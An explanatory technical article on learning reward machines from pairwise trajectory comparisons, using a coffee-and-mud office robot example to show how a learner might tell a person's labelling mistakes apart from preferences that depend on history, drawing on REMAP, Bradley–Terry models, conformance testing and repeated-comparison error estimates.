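# Telling human inconsistency apart from hidden memory in trajectory preferences

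## Trajectory comparisons, reward machines and contradictory answers

In preference-based learning, a person teaches a computer program a goal through choices instead of formulas. The program shows the person two examples of behaviour at a time, the person picks the better one, and the program infers a scoring rule that agrees with many such picks. When the order of events matters to the person, a natural scoring rule is a reward machine, a small finite automaton that reads events one by one, changes state and gives out rewards along the way. The person's answers may fit no version of the automaton being used, either because the person made a mistake or because the answers, though sound, depend on something earlier in the sequence that the automaton has too few states to track.

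### Coffee and mud

Suppose an office robot's day consists of four kinds of event: taking coffee (c), crossing a muddy rug (r), wiping its feet (w) and making a delivery (d). A trajectory is a finite sequence of these events that a person watches and judges. It can be written as a string of labels, so r c w d means that the robot crossed the rug, took the coffee, wiped its feet and made a delivery. A comparison is a question asking which of two trajectories the person prefers, together with the answer.

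The person in this example prefers c d to c w d, because the robot's feet are clean and wiping them only delays the coffee. The same person prefers r c w d to r c d, because in that case there is mud to wipe off.

Suppose the learner's current machine has two states, "no coffee" and "coffee", and that crossing the rug and wiping don't change the state. The machine is in "coffee" after both the history c and the history r c. In both cases the remaining choice is between the continuations d and w d, and the machine must rank them the same way from the same state. So the learner has to count one of the answers as a mistake. A set of answers is a contradiction if the learner can't keep the current machine without counting one of them as a mistake.

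A four-state machine, which tracks mud as well as coffee, fits both answers without error. The person's answers are also consistent with each other, since the two comparisons involve four different trajectories and a single ranking (c d first, c w d and r c w d tied behind it, r c d last) produces both. They don't form a cycle, the textbook symptom of inconsistency, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The answers conflict only with a machine that has too little memory, although the learner can't rule out that a careless click caused the conflict.

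### The machine and its rewards

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. In its simple form, a reward machine has a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, possibly some terminal states where the task ends, a transition function δ and a reward function ρ. When the machine is in state u and reads the label ℓ, it moves to δ(u, ℓ) and outputs the reward ρ(u, ℓ). In the full definition, a label is the set of all propositions true at that moment, but one event at a time is enough for the coffee example. The paper uses a similar example, in which a robot in a grid-world office gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office and nothing if it steps on a decoration on the way. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent version that has an accepting state for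 success and a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure, but works the same way.

The return G of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards the machine outputs while reading it. Many authors also discount each later reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

The contradiction is easy to see from the returns. Let x be the reward that the two-state machine gives for wiping with coffee in hand. Inserting w into either c d or r c d changes the return by x. Preferring c d to c w d requires x < 0, but preferring r c w d to r c d requires x > 0. Discounting doesn't remove the contradiction, because the history r c is one label longer than c, which multiplies the difference by γ without changing its sign. For the four-state machine, suppose the reward is 10 for delivering coffee on clean feet, 4 for delivering it on muddy feet, −1 for wiping and 0 for everything else.

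| Trajectory | Return, two states | Return, four states |
|---|---|---|
| c d | 10 | 10 |
| c w d | 10 + x | 9 |
| r c w d | 10 + x | 9 |
| r c d | 10 | 4 |

A two-state machine that tracked mud but not coffee would fit these two answers just as well. Other answers require the machine to track coffee too, such as a preference for c d over d c, which have the same events in a different order.

Most reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, assumes that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. In the coffee example, the same delivery earns a reward of 10 or 4 depending on what happened earlier, so the reward is non-Markovian, and the machine's state records the relevant part of the past. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine with one state can represent any Markovian reward, and that more states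 can capture any distinction among histories that a finite set of regular expressions can express, but that reward machines cannot count without bound. No finite machine could therefore represent the preferences of a person for whom each crossing of the rug is worse than the last, without limit.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to human judges in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They write the return as a sum of rewards that depend on the visible state, the action and a hidden state that is updated at each step. The hidden state may stand for a feature of the environment that the person notices and the model leaves out, as with mud, or for something in the person's own mind that affects how they respond to each new event. In their Key task, the agent earns reward from a treasure zone only if it has already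 passed through a zone holding a key. The model's input is the agent's position, so a model without memory cannot distinguish an arrival with the key from an arrival without it. In their Charger task, the payoff grows with the time the agent spent in a charging zone. A program computed the returns in these experiments and no person compared trajectories, so the results show what a memoryless model cannot represent but not how often people judge this way.

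Hidden memory, then, means that the person's preferences depend on some part of the trajectory's history that the fitted machine has no state for. Whether the memory is hidden depends on the machine, so it is no longer hidden once the coffee machine has its two extra states.

### From returns to answers

People do not always pick the trajectory with the higher return, so a learner needs a rule that turns returns into probabilities of answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule:

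P(A preferred to B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)) = σ(G(A) − G(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the returns are equal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the canonical basis for reward models, and also gives the older form p_A / (p_A + p_B), in which each item has a positive strength p; setting p equal to the exponential of the score makes the two forms identical. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, summing a learned reward over each clip. A multiplier on the returns, the rationality constant β, sets how sharply the person discriminates: at β = 0 the answers are coin flips, and as β grows they become deterministic.

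A simpler rule is that the person answers against their own underlying preference with a fixed probability e, the error rate, however far apart the trajectories are. For the coffee answers, with the four-state returns and β = 1, Bradley–Terry gives the person a 73% chance of choosing c d over c w d (10 against 9) and a 99% chance of choosing r c w d over r c d (9 against 4), while a constant error rate gives 1 − e for both. Bradley–Terry also penalizes the two-state machine fairly lightly for these answers. If x is zero, both pairs are ties, so either answer is equally likely and neither needs to count as a mistake.

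In practice, researchers often mix the rules. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters have some constant chance of error however large the difference in reward. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5%. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated teachers, includes one that always identifies the better trajectory but flips its answer with probability 0.1. With errors at that rate, the two leading learners tested often did poorly, though they did fairly well with correct labels.

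Both rules assume that people compare summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead that people compare regret, meaning how far each segment of behaviour falls short of the best decisions available. In the paper's example, one clip shows a car speeding at a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. Summed reward ranks the first clip higher because it contains no penalty yet, but most people would not. In the paper's grid-world study, regret predicted human choices better than summed reward did. This dispute mostly doesn't affect the coffee example, because the two accounts make the same predictions when transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same place and run to the end of the task. The predictions can differ for clips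 cut from the middle of a task.

### How REMAP learns a machine from comparisons

The algorithm closest to the coffee problem is REMAP, which Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) introduced in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*. It builds on Angluin's L*, a classic method for learning an automaton by asking for the value of one sequence at a time (in the original, whether the sequence belongs to a language). In place of each value, REMAP gets only a "better", "worse" or "equal" judgment between two sequences.

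REMAP's central record is a table in which each row represents a history, each column a continuation, and each cell the value of the whole trajectory they form. The rows cover a set of recorded histories and every extension of those histories by one label. L* fills the cells with known values, whereas REMAP fills them with symbols for unknown values, such as v₁, and keeps a separate list of what the comparisons have revealed about them.

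1. It puts a fresh unknown in every empty cell and asks enough comparisons to sort all the trajectories in the table. Sorting relies on transitivity: if A beat B and B beat C, REMAP need not ask about A and C.
2. It merges equals. When the person calls two trajectories equally good, their unknowns become one, so the table never holds more distinct symbols than there are possible output values.
3. It checks that the table is closed, which means that the row of every one-label extension matches the row of some recorded history. An extension with a row of its own joins the recorded histories and becomes a new state.
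4. It checks consistency. Two recorded histories with identical rows should still have identical rows after the same next label. If some label pulls them apart, REMAP adds the continuation that exposed the difference as a new column.
5. It reads a machine off the table. Distinct rows become states, the rows of the extensions give the transitions, and a constraint solver finds numbers for the unknowns that satisfy every recorded inequality.
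6. It asks the teacher whether this machine is right, which is an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a trajectory that it misjudges, along with the correct value. REMAP adds that trajectory and all its beginnings to the recorded histories and goes round again.

The learner adds a state for mud when the consistency check fails. Suppose c and r c are both recorded histories, and the person is indifferent between them as they stand because nobody has received any coffee yet. Their rows match, so the learner treats them as one state. When the learner appends d to each, the person prefers c d to r c d, so the check fails. The learner then adds d as a column, which splits the rows and gives the machine a state for mud. All of this follows from a single comparison. If the person were actually indifferent between c d and r c d but clicked the wrong button, the same steps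 would add an unnecessary state.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP ends with the smallest automaton that reproduces the teacher's preferences. Each failed equivalence query either adds a state or fixes an output value, so a target with n states and k possible outputs takes at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries, or six for four states and three outputs. The number of comparisons grows no faster than m n² ln(m n²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample. If nobody can inspect the whole machine, random sampling can replace the exact equivalence check, but the guarantee weakens to "probably approximately correct". Being 95% sure of misjudging at most 5% of trajectories drawn from the sampling distribution takes 74 random trajectories at the first check and 199 at the tenth. On 14 tasks in two grid worlds, REMAP recovered the right machine every time with exact checks, and its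 success rate with sampled checks approached 100% as the sample size grew.

Being able to choose its own questions helps a learner a lot here. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) study a learner that instead receives a fixed batch of comparisons. They prove that deciding whether any automaton with at most a given number of states fits the batch is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They too assume that the answers come from a true automaton, without errors.

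All of REMAP's teachers were programs. Its guarantee requires a teacher who gives the correct value with each counterexample and has consistent preferences, and a person might fail to meet either requirement. Comparisons appeal to researchers because people find them easier than absolute judgements, and *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that they are cheaper to collect and less prone to mislabelling. Asking for a value means asking for an absolute judgement again. Consistency is the more serious requirement, because the solver is certain to find numbers for its unknowns only if the teacher's preferences are consistent, and the procedure has no way to treat an answer as a mistake. Hsiung and colleagues list inconsistency among their topics for future work.

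### Final output against summed reward

REMAP also differs from the usual treatment of reward machines in what it assumes the person compares. It values a trajectory by the output of the state it ends in, rather than by the sum of its rewards. Rahmani and Fu also rank trajectories by their final state. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes a reward machine as a Moore machine, an automaton with outputs attached to its states, whose state after a sequence gives the current reward rather than the total.

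The difference in scoring convention alone can create a contradiction. If only the last reward from the four-state coffee machine counts, c d and c w d tie, because both end on 10. The person's preference for c d then contradicts the machine, although the same machine fitted that preference perfectly under the other convention.

Summed reward can express anything that final output can, with the same number of states. If the reward for each move is the output of the new state minus the output of the old one, the undiscounted sum equals the final output minus a constant. The converse is false because a finite automaton has only finitely many outputs, while summed rewards can take infinitely many values. For example, if each wipe has a reward of −1, the trajectories c w d, c w w d, c w w w d and so on have returns that decrease without limit from 9 to 8 to 7 and below. REMAP's guarantee therefore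 covers a person who sorts trajectories into a fixed number of grades. It covers a person who adds up rewards and penalties only if there are finitely many possible totals, and the automaton then needs extra states to track the running total.

### What each wrong diagnosis costs

If the learner mistakes a person's slip for memory, it adds unnecessary states to its machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) reports this happening in a related problem, where the noise was in numerical rewards rather than human choices. In one task, an agent finds equipment, digs up ore and sells it at a fluctuating price. A standard learner that looks for the smallest machine fitting every observed reward exactly kept proposing larger machines until it ran out of time. It failed the same way on a second task, about farming. Without the noise, it did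 as well as the other methods. This evidence applies to comparisons only by analogy, but the analogy is close because REMAP also looks for the smallest machine that fits all its data.

Invented states do harm even when the search finishes. REMAP's bound on comparisons contains the square of the number of states, so going from four states to eight more than quadruples the bound, and the person has to answer those questions. The robot may also start to behave differently after some history that nobody cares about. This second harm can fade if fresh, independent answers keep accumulating, because the rewards in a superfluous state should then drift towards those of the state it duplicates.

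Suppose the memory is real and the learner treats it as human error. With x below zero, the two-state coffee machine never has the robot wipe its feet, which loses 5 on every muddy trip by the numbers above. With x above zero, the robot always wipes and loses 1 on every clean trip. If the questions about wiping are split evenly between clean and muddy trips, no two-state coffee machine that strictly ranks the options can agree with more than half of the answers, so a careful person appears to be guessing. A learner that estimates one error rate for the whole session will then distrust that person's good answers on other matters. More comparisons do not fix this, because the learner is still fitting them with a machine that has too few states.

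Some existing safeguards are prone to this second kind of loss. Shah and colleagues' algorithm can identify and ignore sets of inconsistent answers, such as a cycle from A to B to C and back to A. This is sensible for cycles, and the coffee answers would survive because they contain no cycle. But a learner that also ignored all answers that conflicted with a reward machine of limited size would delete the preference about mud.

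Parac and colleagues, who study faulty sensors that report the wrong events, use a softer method that makes the trade-off explicit. Each example carries a penalty, and the learner minimises the size of its hypothesis plus the penalties of the examples it leaves unexplained. If an example's penalty is infinite, the learner must explain it, however large the hypothesis becomes. If we apply this method to the coffee answers and measure size in states, the four-state machine beats the coffee-only machine exactly when the penalty for ignoring one answer is more than two. From the same two answers, the learner therefore concludes that the robot should wipe its feet after the rug if the penalty is three, and that the person made a mistake if it is one.

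## What the answers alone cannot settle

In the coffee example, the diagnosis depended on the penalty for ignoring an answer because the two answers could not settle it. Even two hundred answers might not be enough. If no comparison is repeated and the answers contain no cycle, a machine with enough memory fits all of them perfectly, and a small machine also fits them if the learner allows for mistakes.

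### Two explanations that always fit

If the learner asks for a finite number of comparisons, never repeats one, and the answers contain no cycle, then some reward machine is consistent with every answer, and the proof shows how to construct it.

1. Rank the trajectories. Without a cycle, at least one trajectory lost none of its comparisons. Put it first, set it aside and repeat with the rest. Every winner ends up above the trajectory it beat. Give each trajectory a number G that falls from the top of the list to the bottom.
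2. Give every history its own state, counting as a history any beginning of a compared trajectory, from the empty string to the whole trajectory. Reading the label ℓ in state h leads to state hℓ. Only one string leads to each state, so the states form a tree.
3. Set the rewards. Let V(h) equal G if h is a whole compared trajectory and 0 otherwise, and let the step from h to hℓ earn V(hℓ) − V(h). The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so every compared trajectory has a return of exactly G.

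If rewards are discounted, dividing each reward by the power of γ that later multiplies it gives the same result. Any label that leads out of the tree can go to one spare state with zero reward. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the same kind of tree, called an observation tree, to record everything a tester has seen an unknown machine do.

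For the coffee answers, the tree has ten states besides the spare one, and only four steps need a reward: d earns 10 after c, 9 after c w, 9 after r c w and 4 after r c. If the person had preferred r c d to r c w d, swapping the last two rewards would have fitted that answer equally well. The tree can fit all four combinations of answers to the two questions, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the person cares about mud. The tree is also useless for prediction, because a trajectory such as r r c d leaves it at the second r and gets a return of zero whatever the person thinks of a second crossing.

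The opposite explanation is that the two-state machine is right and the person made a mistake. With wiping at −1, the machine fits the first answer but not the second, so the second is the mistake. If the person errs independently with probability e each time, these two answers have probability (1 − e)e, or 9% when e is 0.1. For m answers of which k contradict the machine, the probability is eᵏ(1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. This becomes tiny over a long run of contradictions but never reaches zero.

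So the answers can't rule out either explanation. Comparing how well they fit doesn't settle the matter either. A bigger machine can always copy a smaller one, so adding memory never worsens the best available fit. With e at 0.1, the four-state machine gives the two answers a probability of 81%, and the tree with no errors gives them 100%. To choose a machine smaller than the tree, a learner needs a penalty for extra states, and the answers don't determine how large that penalty should be.

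### Contradictions that prove an error

A deterministic machine that gives each trajectory a single value G cannot fit every set of answers, however much memory it has. If a person prefers A to B and later, shown the same two trajectories, prefers B to A, the machine would need both G(A) > G(B) and G(B) > G(A). It also cannot fit a cycle, in which the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no three numbers satisfy G(A) > G(B) > G(C) > G(A).

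In the coffee setting, a person might prefer c d to c w d, c w d to r c d, and r c d to c d. The four-state returns of 10, 9 and 4 point to the last answer as the mistake, but the cycle alone does not, because a tree can fit any two of the three answers. A cycle therefore shows that at least one answer is mistaken, but not which one. If several cycles share no comparisons, each contains at least one separate mistake, so counting them gives the learner a minimum number of errors.

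The absence of cycles is much weaker evidence. Suppose the person truly ranks A above B above C and errs independently with probability e on each of the three comparisons. A cycle appears if the person errs only on A against C, or errs on both of the other comparisons but not on that one. These cases have probabilities e(1 − e)² and e²(1 − e), which add up to e(1 − e). At e = 0.1 that is 9%, while 27% of such triples contain at least one error, so about two-thirds of the triples with an error look consistent. Comparisons between unconnected pairs, like the two in the coffee example, can't form a cycle.

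A cycle can reflect a person's real preferences rather than a mistake. Someone who judges some pairs of trajectories by speed and others by cleanliness may produce the same cycle every time. The assumption that each trajectory has a single value is then wrong, and adding states to the machine doesn't fix it. The same person's preferences may also depend on hidden memory of something else, so a cycle doesn't rule out that the machine has too few states.

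The coffee contradiction is of a weaker kind, because adding states to the machine removes it. Any contradiction across different histories proves only that the machine has too few states or that the person made an error.

This sorting depends on what the person watched, not on how the learner recorded it. Two video clips may both be recorded as the string r c d even though one shows far more mud than the other. Opposite answers in comparisons involving these clips then point to a missing label, because the comparisons were not identical.

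### Fresh and persistent errors

A fresh error occurs independently, with some probability, each time the person answers a comparison. If the person is right more often than wrong, repeating the comparison many times should give mostly correct answers. A persistent error recurs whenever the same comparison does. For example, a person who always overlooks a brief rug crossing in one particular clip will misjudge that clip each time it appears.

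Choices alone cannot separate a persistent error from a preference. Suppose a person gives the same answer, f(A, B), every time they compare A and B. Any set of preferences fits these answers if we assume the person is persistently wrong on exactly those comparisons where the preferences differ from f. In the coffee example, "this person minds mud" and "this person doesn't mind mud but always misreads the clips with a rug in them" predict the same clicks, however often the learner asks.

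Persistent errors can still produce cycles if they are random. Three comparisons with independent persistent errors form a cycle with the same probability as before, e(1 − e). Asking them again reproduces the cycle, so the learner can detect a problem even though every repeated answer agrees with the earlier one. Errors that follow a consistent ranking don't produce cycles.

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied how persistent errors affect automaton learning when a program, not a person, answers. The learner asked whether a string belonged to a language. For each string, the program reversed the true answer with a small probability p, then stored the result and never changed it. Across fifty random automata, the learned automaton was wrong on about 0.006% of strings when p was 0.001, so the learner had removed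 most of the noise. When p was 0.01, it was wrong on about 12.6%, far more than the noisy answers themselves. The change between these outcomes came near 0.0025, a much lower error rate than is usually assumed for human raters. When the errors instead followed a rule based on a running count of the labels, the learner usually ended up closer to the device giving these answers than to the original automaton, however rare the errors were.

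Ye and colleagues also prove that random persistent errors almost surely produce a language that no computer program can list, so no finite automaton can match it. In principle this distinguishes random errors from finite memory, but only with infinitely many answers, because every finite set of answers fits some tree-shaped automaton. If the errors follow a rule that a finite automaton can express, even infinitely many answers can't distinguish them from memory. For example, a person who misjudges every delivery after a rug crossing can give exactly the same answers as someone whose preferences include a memory state for mud.

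### One answer per question, or two

When errors are fresh, a second answer to the same question gives information that a single answer cannot. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this for models that predict uncertain responses. They distinguish noise in the responses (aleatoric uncertainty) from gaps in the model's information about the process that produces them (epistemic uncertainty). Their example is a model that predicts heads with probability 50%. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. In both cases, a single flip is equally likely to land heads or tails.

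The two-state coffee machine can have this problem. Suppose the learner asks many times whether the robot should wipe its feet or deliver at once. Each question follows a different history that ends with coffee in hand, and half the histories are clean and half muddy. The machine makes the same prediction for all of them. A person who answers by flipping a coin and a person who wants wiping only after mud, and always then, would both choose wiping half the time.

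The learner now collects two independent answers to each question. The covariance in the last column is the chance that both answers favour wiping, minus the square of the chance that any given answer does.

| Person | One answer favours wiping | Both answers favour wiping | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Minds mud, errs 10% of the time | 50% | 41% | 0.16 |
| Minds mud, never errs | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

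The theorem explains the last column. Let p be the probability of a given answer to one question. Because the two answers are independent, the probability of getting that answer twice is p². The average of p² over the questions that the model groups together, minus the square of the average p, is the variance of p across those questions. That variance is zero if the questions all have the same p, and positive if the model has merged questions with different values of p.

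Johnson and colleagues state the theorem for models that are calibrated on pairs, meaning that their predicted frequencies for pairs of answers match the true averages over the questions they group together. They show that such a model's covariance measures exactly how much the true probabilities vary within each group. To train the model, they give it one answer as input while it predicts the other. A model that already predicts the true probabilities gains nothing from this extra input. For yes-or-no responses, they also derive confidence intervals from a set of paired responses that are valid even when the model is badly calibrated.

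With one answer per question, noise cannot be separated from ignorance without further assumptions. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to numerical responses and shows that if someone enters a single response twice in place of a real pair, the covariance equals the total uncertainty, noise and ignorance together. In the coffee example, it would be 0.25 in every row of the table.

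Training several models and checking whether they disagree does not help either. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, an ensemble gave a wrong answer with high confidence because none of its models could represent the true pattern. An ensemble of two-state coffee machines has the same weakness, since its members could agree perfectly even though they all lack a state for mud.

For a learner with a human judge, the theorem has two limits. First, a positive covariance shows that the machine merges questions the person treats differently, but the person might be responding to something other than the history, such as the lighting in the clip. Second, the two answers must be independent. Persistent errors, or a person who remembers and repeats an earlier answer, make the pair agree too often, and the calculation counts that extra agreement as information the machine is missing. Johnson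 and colleagues suggest asking two random experts, which suits image labels. If the goal is to learn one person's preferences, though, a second person may answer differently for reasons that are neither noise nor memory. The experiments in these two papers used image labels, synthetic text, simulated navigation and wind-tunnel measurements, so only the mathematics supports applying their results to trajectory comparisons.

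### Ruling out memory up to a limit

Even if the person's every answer is correct, the learner can't be sure from any finite set of questions that the machine has no missing state. As Vaandrager and Melse point out, if the longest test has N inputs, another machine can behave identically for N inputs and differently afterwards. For example, if no trajectory reaches the fiftieth delivery, a person who stops caring about mud after that delivery gives the same answers as one who always cares.

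A guarantee becomes possible once the learner assumes a maximum number of states. The classic method comes from conformance testing, in which a tester checks an unknown device against a known machine. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, proved that a particular finite set of tests suffices, and M. P. Vasilevskii found the result independently. The name "W-method" comes from W, a set of strings that tells all the known machine's states apart. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give a compact statement. Let the known machine have n states and allow the unknown one up to k more. Each test then has three parts:

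1. a string that brings the known machine to one of its states;
2. any string of at most k + 1 further labels;
3. a string from W.

If the unknown machine passes every test of this form, it agrees with the known machine on all strings, including the infinitely many that nobody tried.

Chow's proof counts the groups of states that the tests can tell apart. The strings in W sort the unknown machine's states into at least n groups, because the tests find a match for each of the known machine's n states. If different states still look alike, reading one more label before applying W separates at least one pair of them. Each extra label therefore adds at least one group until every state is in its own group. This takes at most k labels, because the unknown machine has at most n + k states. The one remaining label checks that each transition leads to the right state.

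The two-state coffee machine has four labels. The empty string and c reach its two states, and W needs only d, which yields 10 with coffee and nothing without. To exclude any different machine, the method needs at most 10 tests if it allows for no extra states, 42 for one extra state, 170 for two and 10,922 for five. In *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), Larrauri and Bloem give a general bound that grows as n² times the number of labels to the power k + 1. They attribute the exponential factor to the arbitrary labels in the middle of each test, which they call unavoidable.

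A hidden state can show up in fewer tests than the guarantee requires. The string c r d, which reveals the mud, is among the first 10 tests. If crossing the rug earns nothing by itself, the two-state machine assigns c r d and c d the same value, while the person prefers c d. The 170 tests are needed to rule out every other machine with up to four states.

These numbers are feasible for small machines. Chow applied the method by hand to a process-control design with five states and four inputs, and it took 48 tests, assuming no extra states. But a test in this theory reveals the unknown machine's actual output, while a comparison reveals only which of two trajectories is better. Ranking one trajectory may therefore take several comparisons, and the learner has to repeat each one because of fresh errors.

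The same tests can exclude much more if the learner makes a different assumption. Instead of limiting the number of states, Vaandrager and Melse limit their depth, so that every state must be reachable by adding a few labels to one of the known starting strings. They prove that the W-method covers this larger class. For the coffee machine, the 170 tests exclude every rival whose states all lie within two labels of the empty string or of c, and such a rival can have as many as 37 states. The tests miss memory that works like a combination lock, where only one exact sequence of events changes the preference. With four labels there are 4,096 possible sequences of length six, and a great many questions could fail to detect a preference that depends on just one of them.

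Research on reward machines has found the same kind of limit. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a machine from how an agent acts after each possible history. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states, but identical behaviour doesn't prove that they lead to the same state. Their follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), shows that histories of length S·u² are long enough for this inference, where S is the number of places and u is an assumed maximum number of machine states. For a grid of 16 cells and at most four machine states, that length is 256 steps. The result assumes that the learner knows the agent's behaviour exactly up to that length. Even then, the learner recovers the machine only up to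 equivalence, because different machines can lead to the same behaviour.

### Inferring preferences and mistakes together

Unlimited data and a limit on memory are still not enough if the learner knows nothing about how the person makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The learner sees only the behaviour p(R). Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The theorem assumes the learner already knows the behaviour perfectly, so further observation can't help. It also covers preferences that depend on the past,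 since the state can include the whole history.

For trajectory comparisons, the planner is the rule that turns returns into answers. Suppose that, over many repetitions, a person chooses c d over c w d 90% of the time and r c w d over r c d 90% of the time. At least three descriptions match these frequencies exactly:

- The person has the four-state preferences and errs 10% of the time.
- The person has the two-state preferences, dislikes all wiping, and errs 10% of the time after a clean history but 90% of the time after a muddy one.
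- The person has the four-state preferences with every reward negated, and picks the worse trajectory 90% of the time.

A robot that used the first description would wipe its feet after crossing the rug. One that used the second would never wipe them, and one that used the third would rather deliver coffee with muddy feet than with clean ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's real preferences and their exact opposites are about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest, such as a planner that ignores rewards combined with a reward function that is zero everywhere. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a real person is more complex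 than these pairs, citing how intricate and variable human biases are.

The coffee example shows that counting states does little to help choose between descriptions. The second description's reward machine has only two states, but its error rule depends on whether there is mud on the robot's feet. This moves the memory of the mud from the preferences to the mistakes, so the reward machine and error rule together still need the same four states.

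Practical learners do not consider such perverse planners. A learner that allows only a single error rate below one half, for example, avoids the problem because it assumes something about human error before it sees any answers, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about who is behaving irrationally and could not have learned this from observation alone.

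Fairly weak assumptions are enough for the coffee problem: the person gives each trajectory a single value, answers each comparison correctly more often than not, and makes errors independently each time. The error rate can vary between comparisons. As the number of repetitions grows, the majority answer to each comparison then converges on the person's actual preference. These assumptions rule out the description with the 90% error rate after mud and the one with negated rewards, since each has the person wrong more often than right on some comparison. If the learner also limits the number or depth of extra states, and can place trajectories precisely enough by comparing them, a finite set of questions can rule out the remaining machines.

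The answers can test only some of these assumptions. A person who answers the same comparison both ways must be making some errors that vary between repetitions, though they may also be making persistent ones. A cycle that survives many repetitions is evidence against the assumption that each trajectory has a single value, or against the assumption that errors are made afresh each time. No pattern of answers can show that the majority is right, because the answers would be the same if every preference and every error were reversed. The limit on extra states also has to come from outside the answers. Chow left it to human judgement, based on the design at hand.

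## Repeating a comparison to measure the person's error rate

When the person in the coffee example prefers r c w d to r c d, a learner with the two-state machine can treat the answer as a slip. If the person gives the same answer an hour later and again the next day, that explanation becomes less plausible each time. How quickly it does so depends on how often this person slips. The learner can estimate that rate by asking some comparisons twice and counting how often the two answers differ.

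### From disagreement to an error rate

Suppose the person errs independently with probability e on each answer. The two answers to a comparison differ if the first is right and the second wrong, or the other way round. Each case has probability e(1 − e), so the probability of disagreement is

D = 2e(1 − e).

Solving for e gives the estimator:

e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

If a person gives the same answer on 68% of repeated comparisons, the disagreement rate D is 0.32, the square root √(1 − 2D) is 0.6, and the error rate e is 0.20. If they give the same answer on only 58.6%, e is about 0.29. The error rate is more than half of D because two errors on the same comparison produce matching answers, which D doesn't count.

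The equation has a second solution, 1 − e, which is 0.80 for the person who agrees 68% of the time. Repeats can't rule it out, so the estimate depends on assuming that the person is right more often than not. If D is above one half, the equation has no solution. Fresh errors can't make two answers differ more often than coin flips would, so a value well above one half means that something else is contributing to the disagreement.

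Psychologists who study choices between gambles use the same idea under the name "true-and-error model". In the version set out by Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, a person truly prefers B to A with probability p in a given block of questions and errs with probability e on each answer. Two answers within the block then have these probabilities:

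- A both times: pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
- B both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- A, then B: e(1 − e)
- B, then A: e(1 − e)

Since p drops out of the last two lines, the learner can estimate the error rate without knowing which trajectory the person prefers. The same lines can be used to check the model, because they imply that switches in the two directions should be about equally common. The model fails on one of Birnbaum's invented data sets, in which 100 pairs of answers include 25 switches from A to B and only 5 from B to A. With trajectory videos, a pattern like that could arise if people noticed a detail on the second viewing that they had missed on the first.

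### Easy and hard comparisons

The estimator assumes that every repeated comparison has the same error rate. If the learner pools easy comparisons with hard ones, the result can be wrong for all of them. The coffee example shows this if the person has the four-state preferences and answers by the Bradley–Terry rule with β = 1:

| Comparison | True error rate | Disagreement on repeats | Estimated error rate |
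|---|---|---|---|
| c d or c w d | 27% | 39% | 27% |
| r c w d or r c d | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Both, pooled equally | 14% on average | 20% | 11% |

The pooled estimate matches neither comparison's error rate and is below their average. This happens whenever error rates differ, because the pooled disagreement is 2ē(1 − ē) − 2Var(e), where ē is the average error rate and Var(e) is the variance of the rates across comparisons.

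Of the two comparisons, the one about mud contradicts the machine that tracks only coffee. The pooled estimate puts the chance of a slip there at 11%, when it is really under 1%, so the learner is too ready to dismiss good evidence of memory. On the other comparison, the learner expects 11% of answers to go against the person's preference but sees 27%, so it may look for memory when the person simply finds the two trajectories almost equally good.

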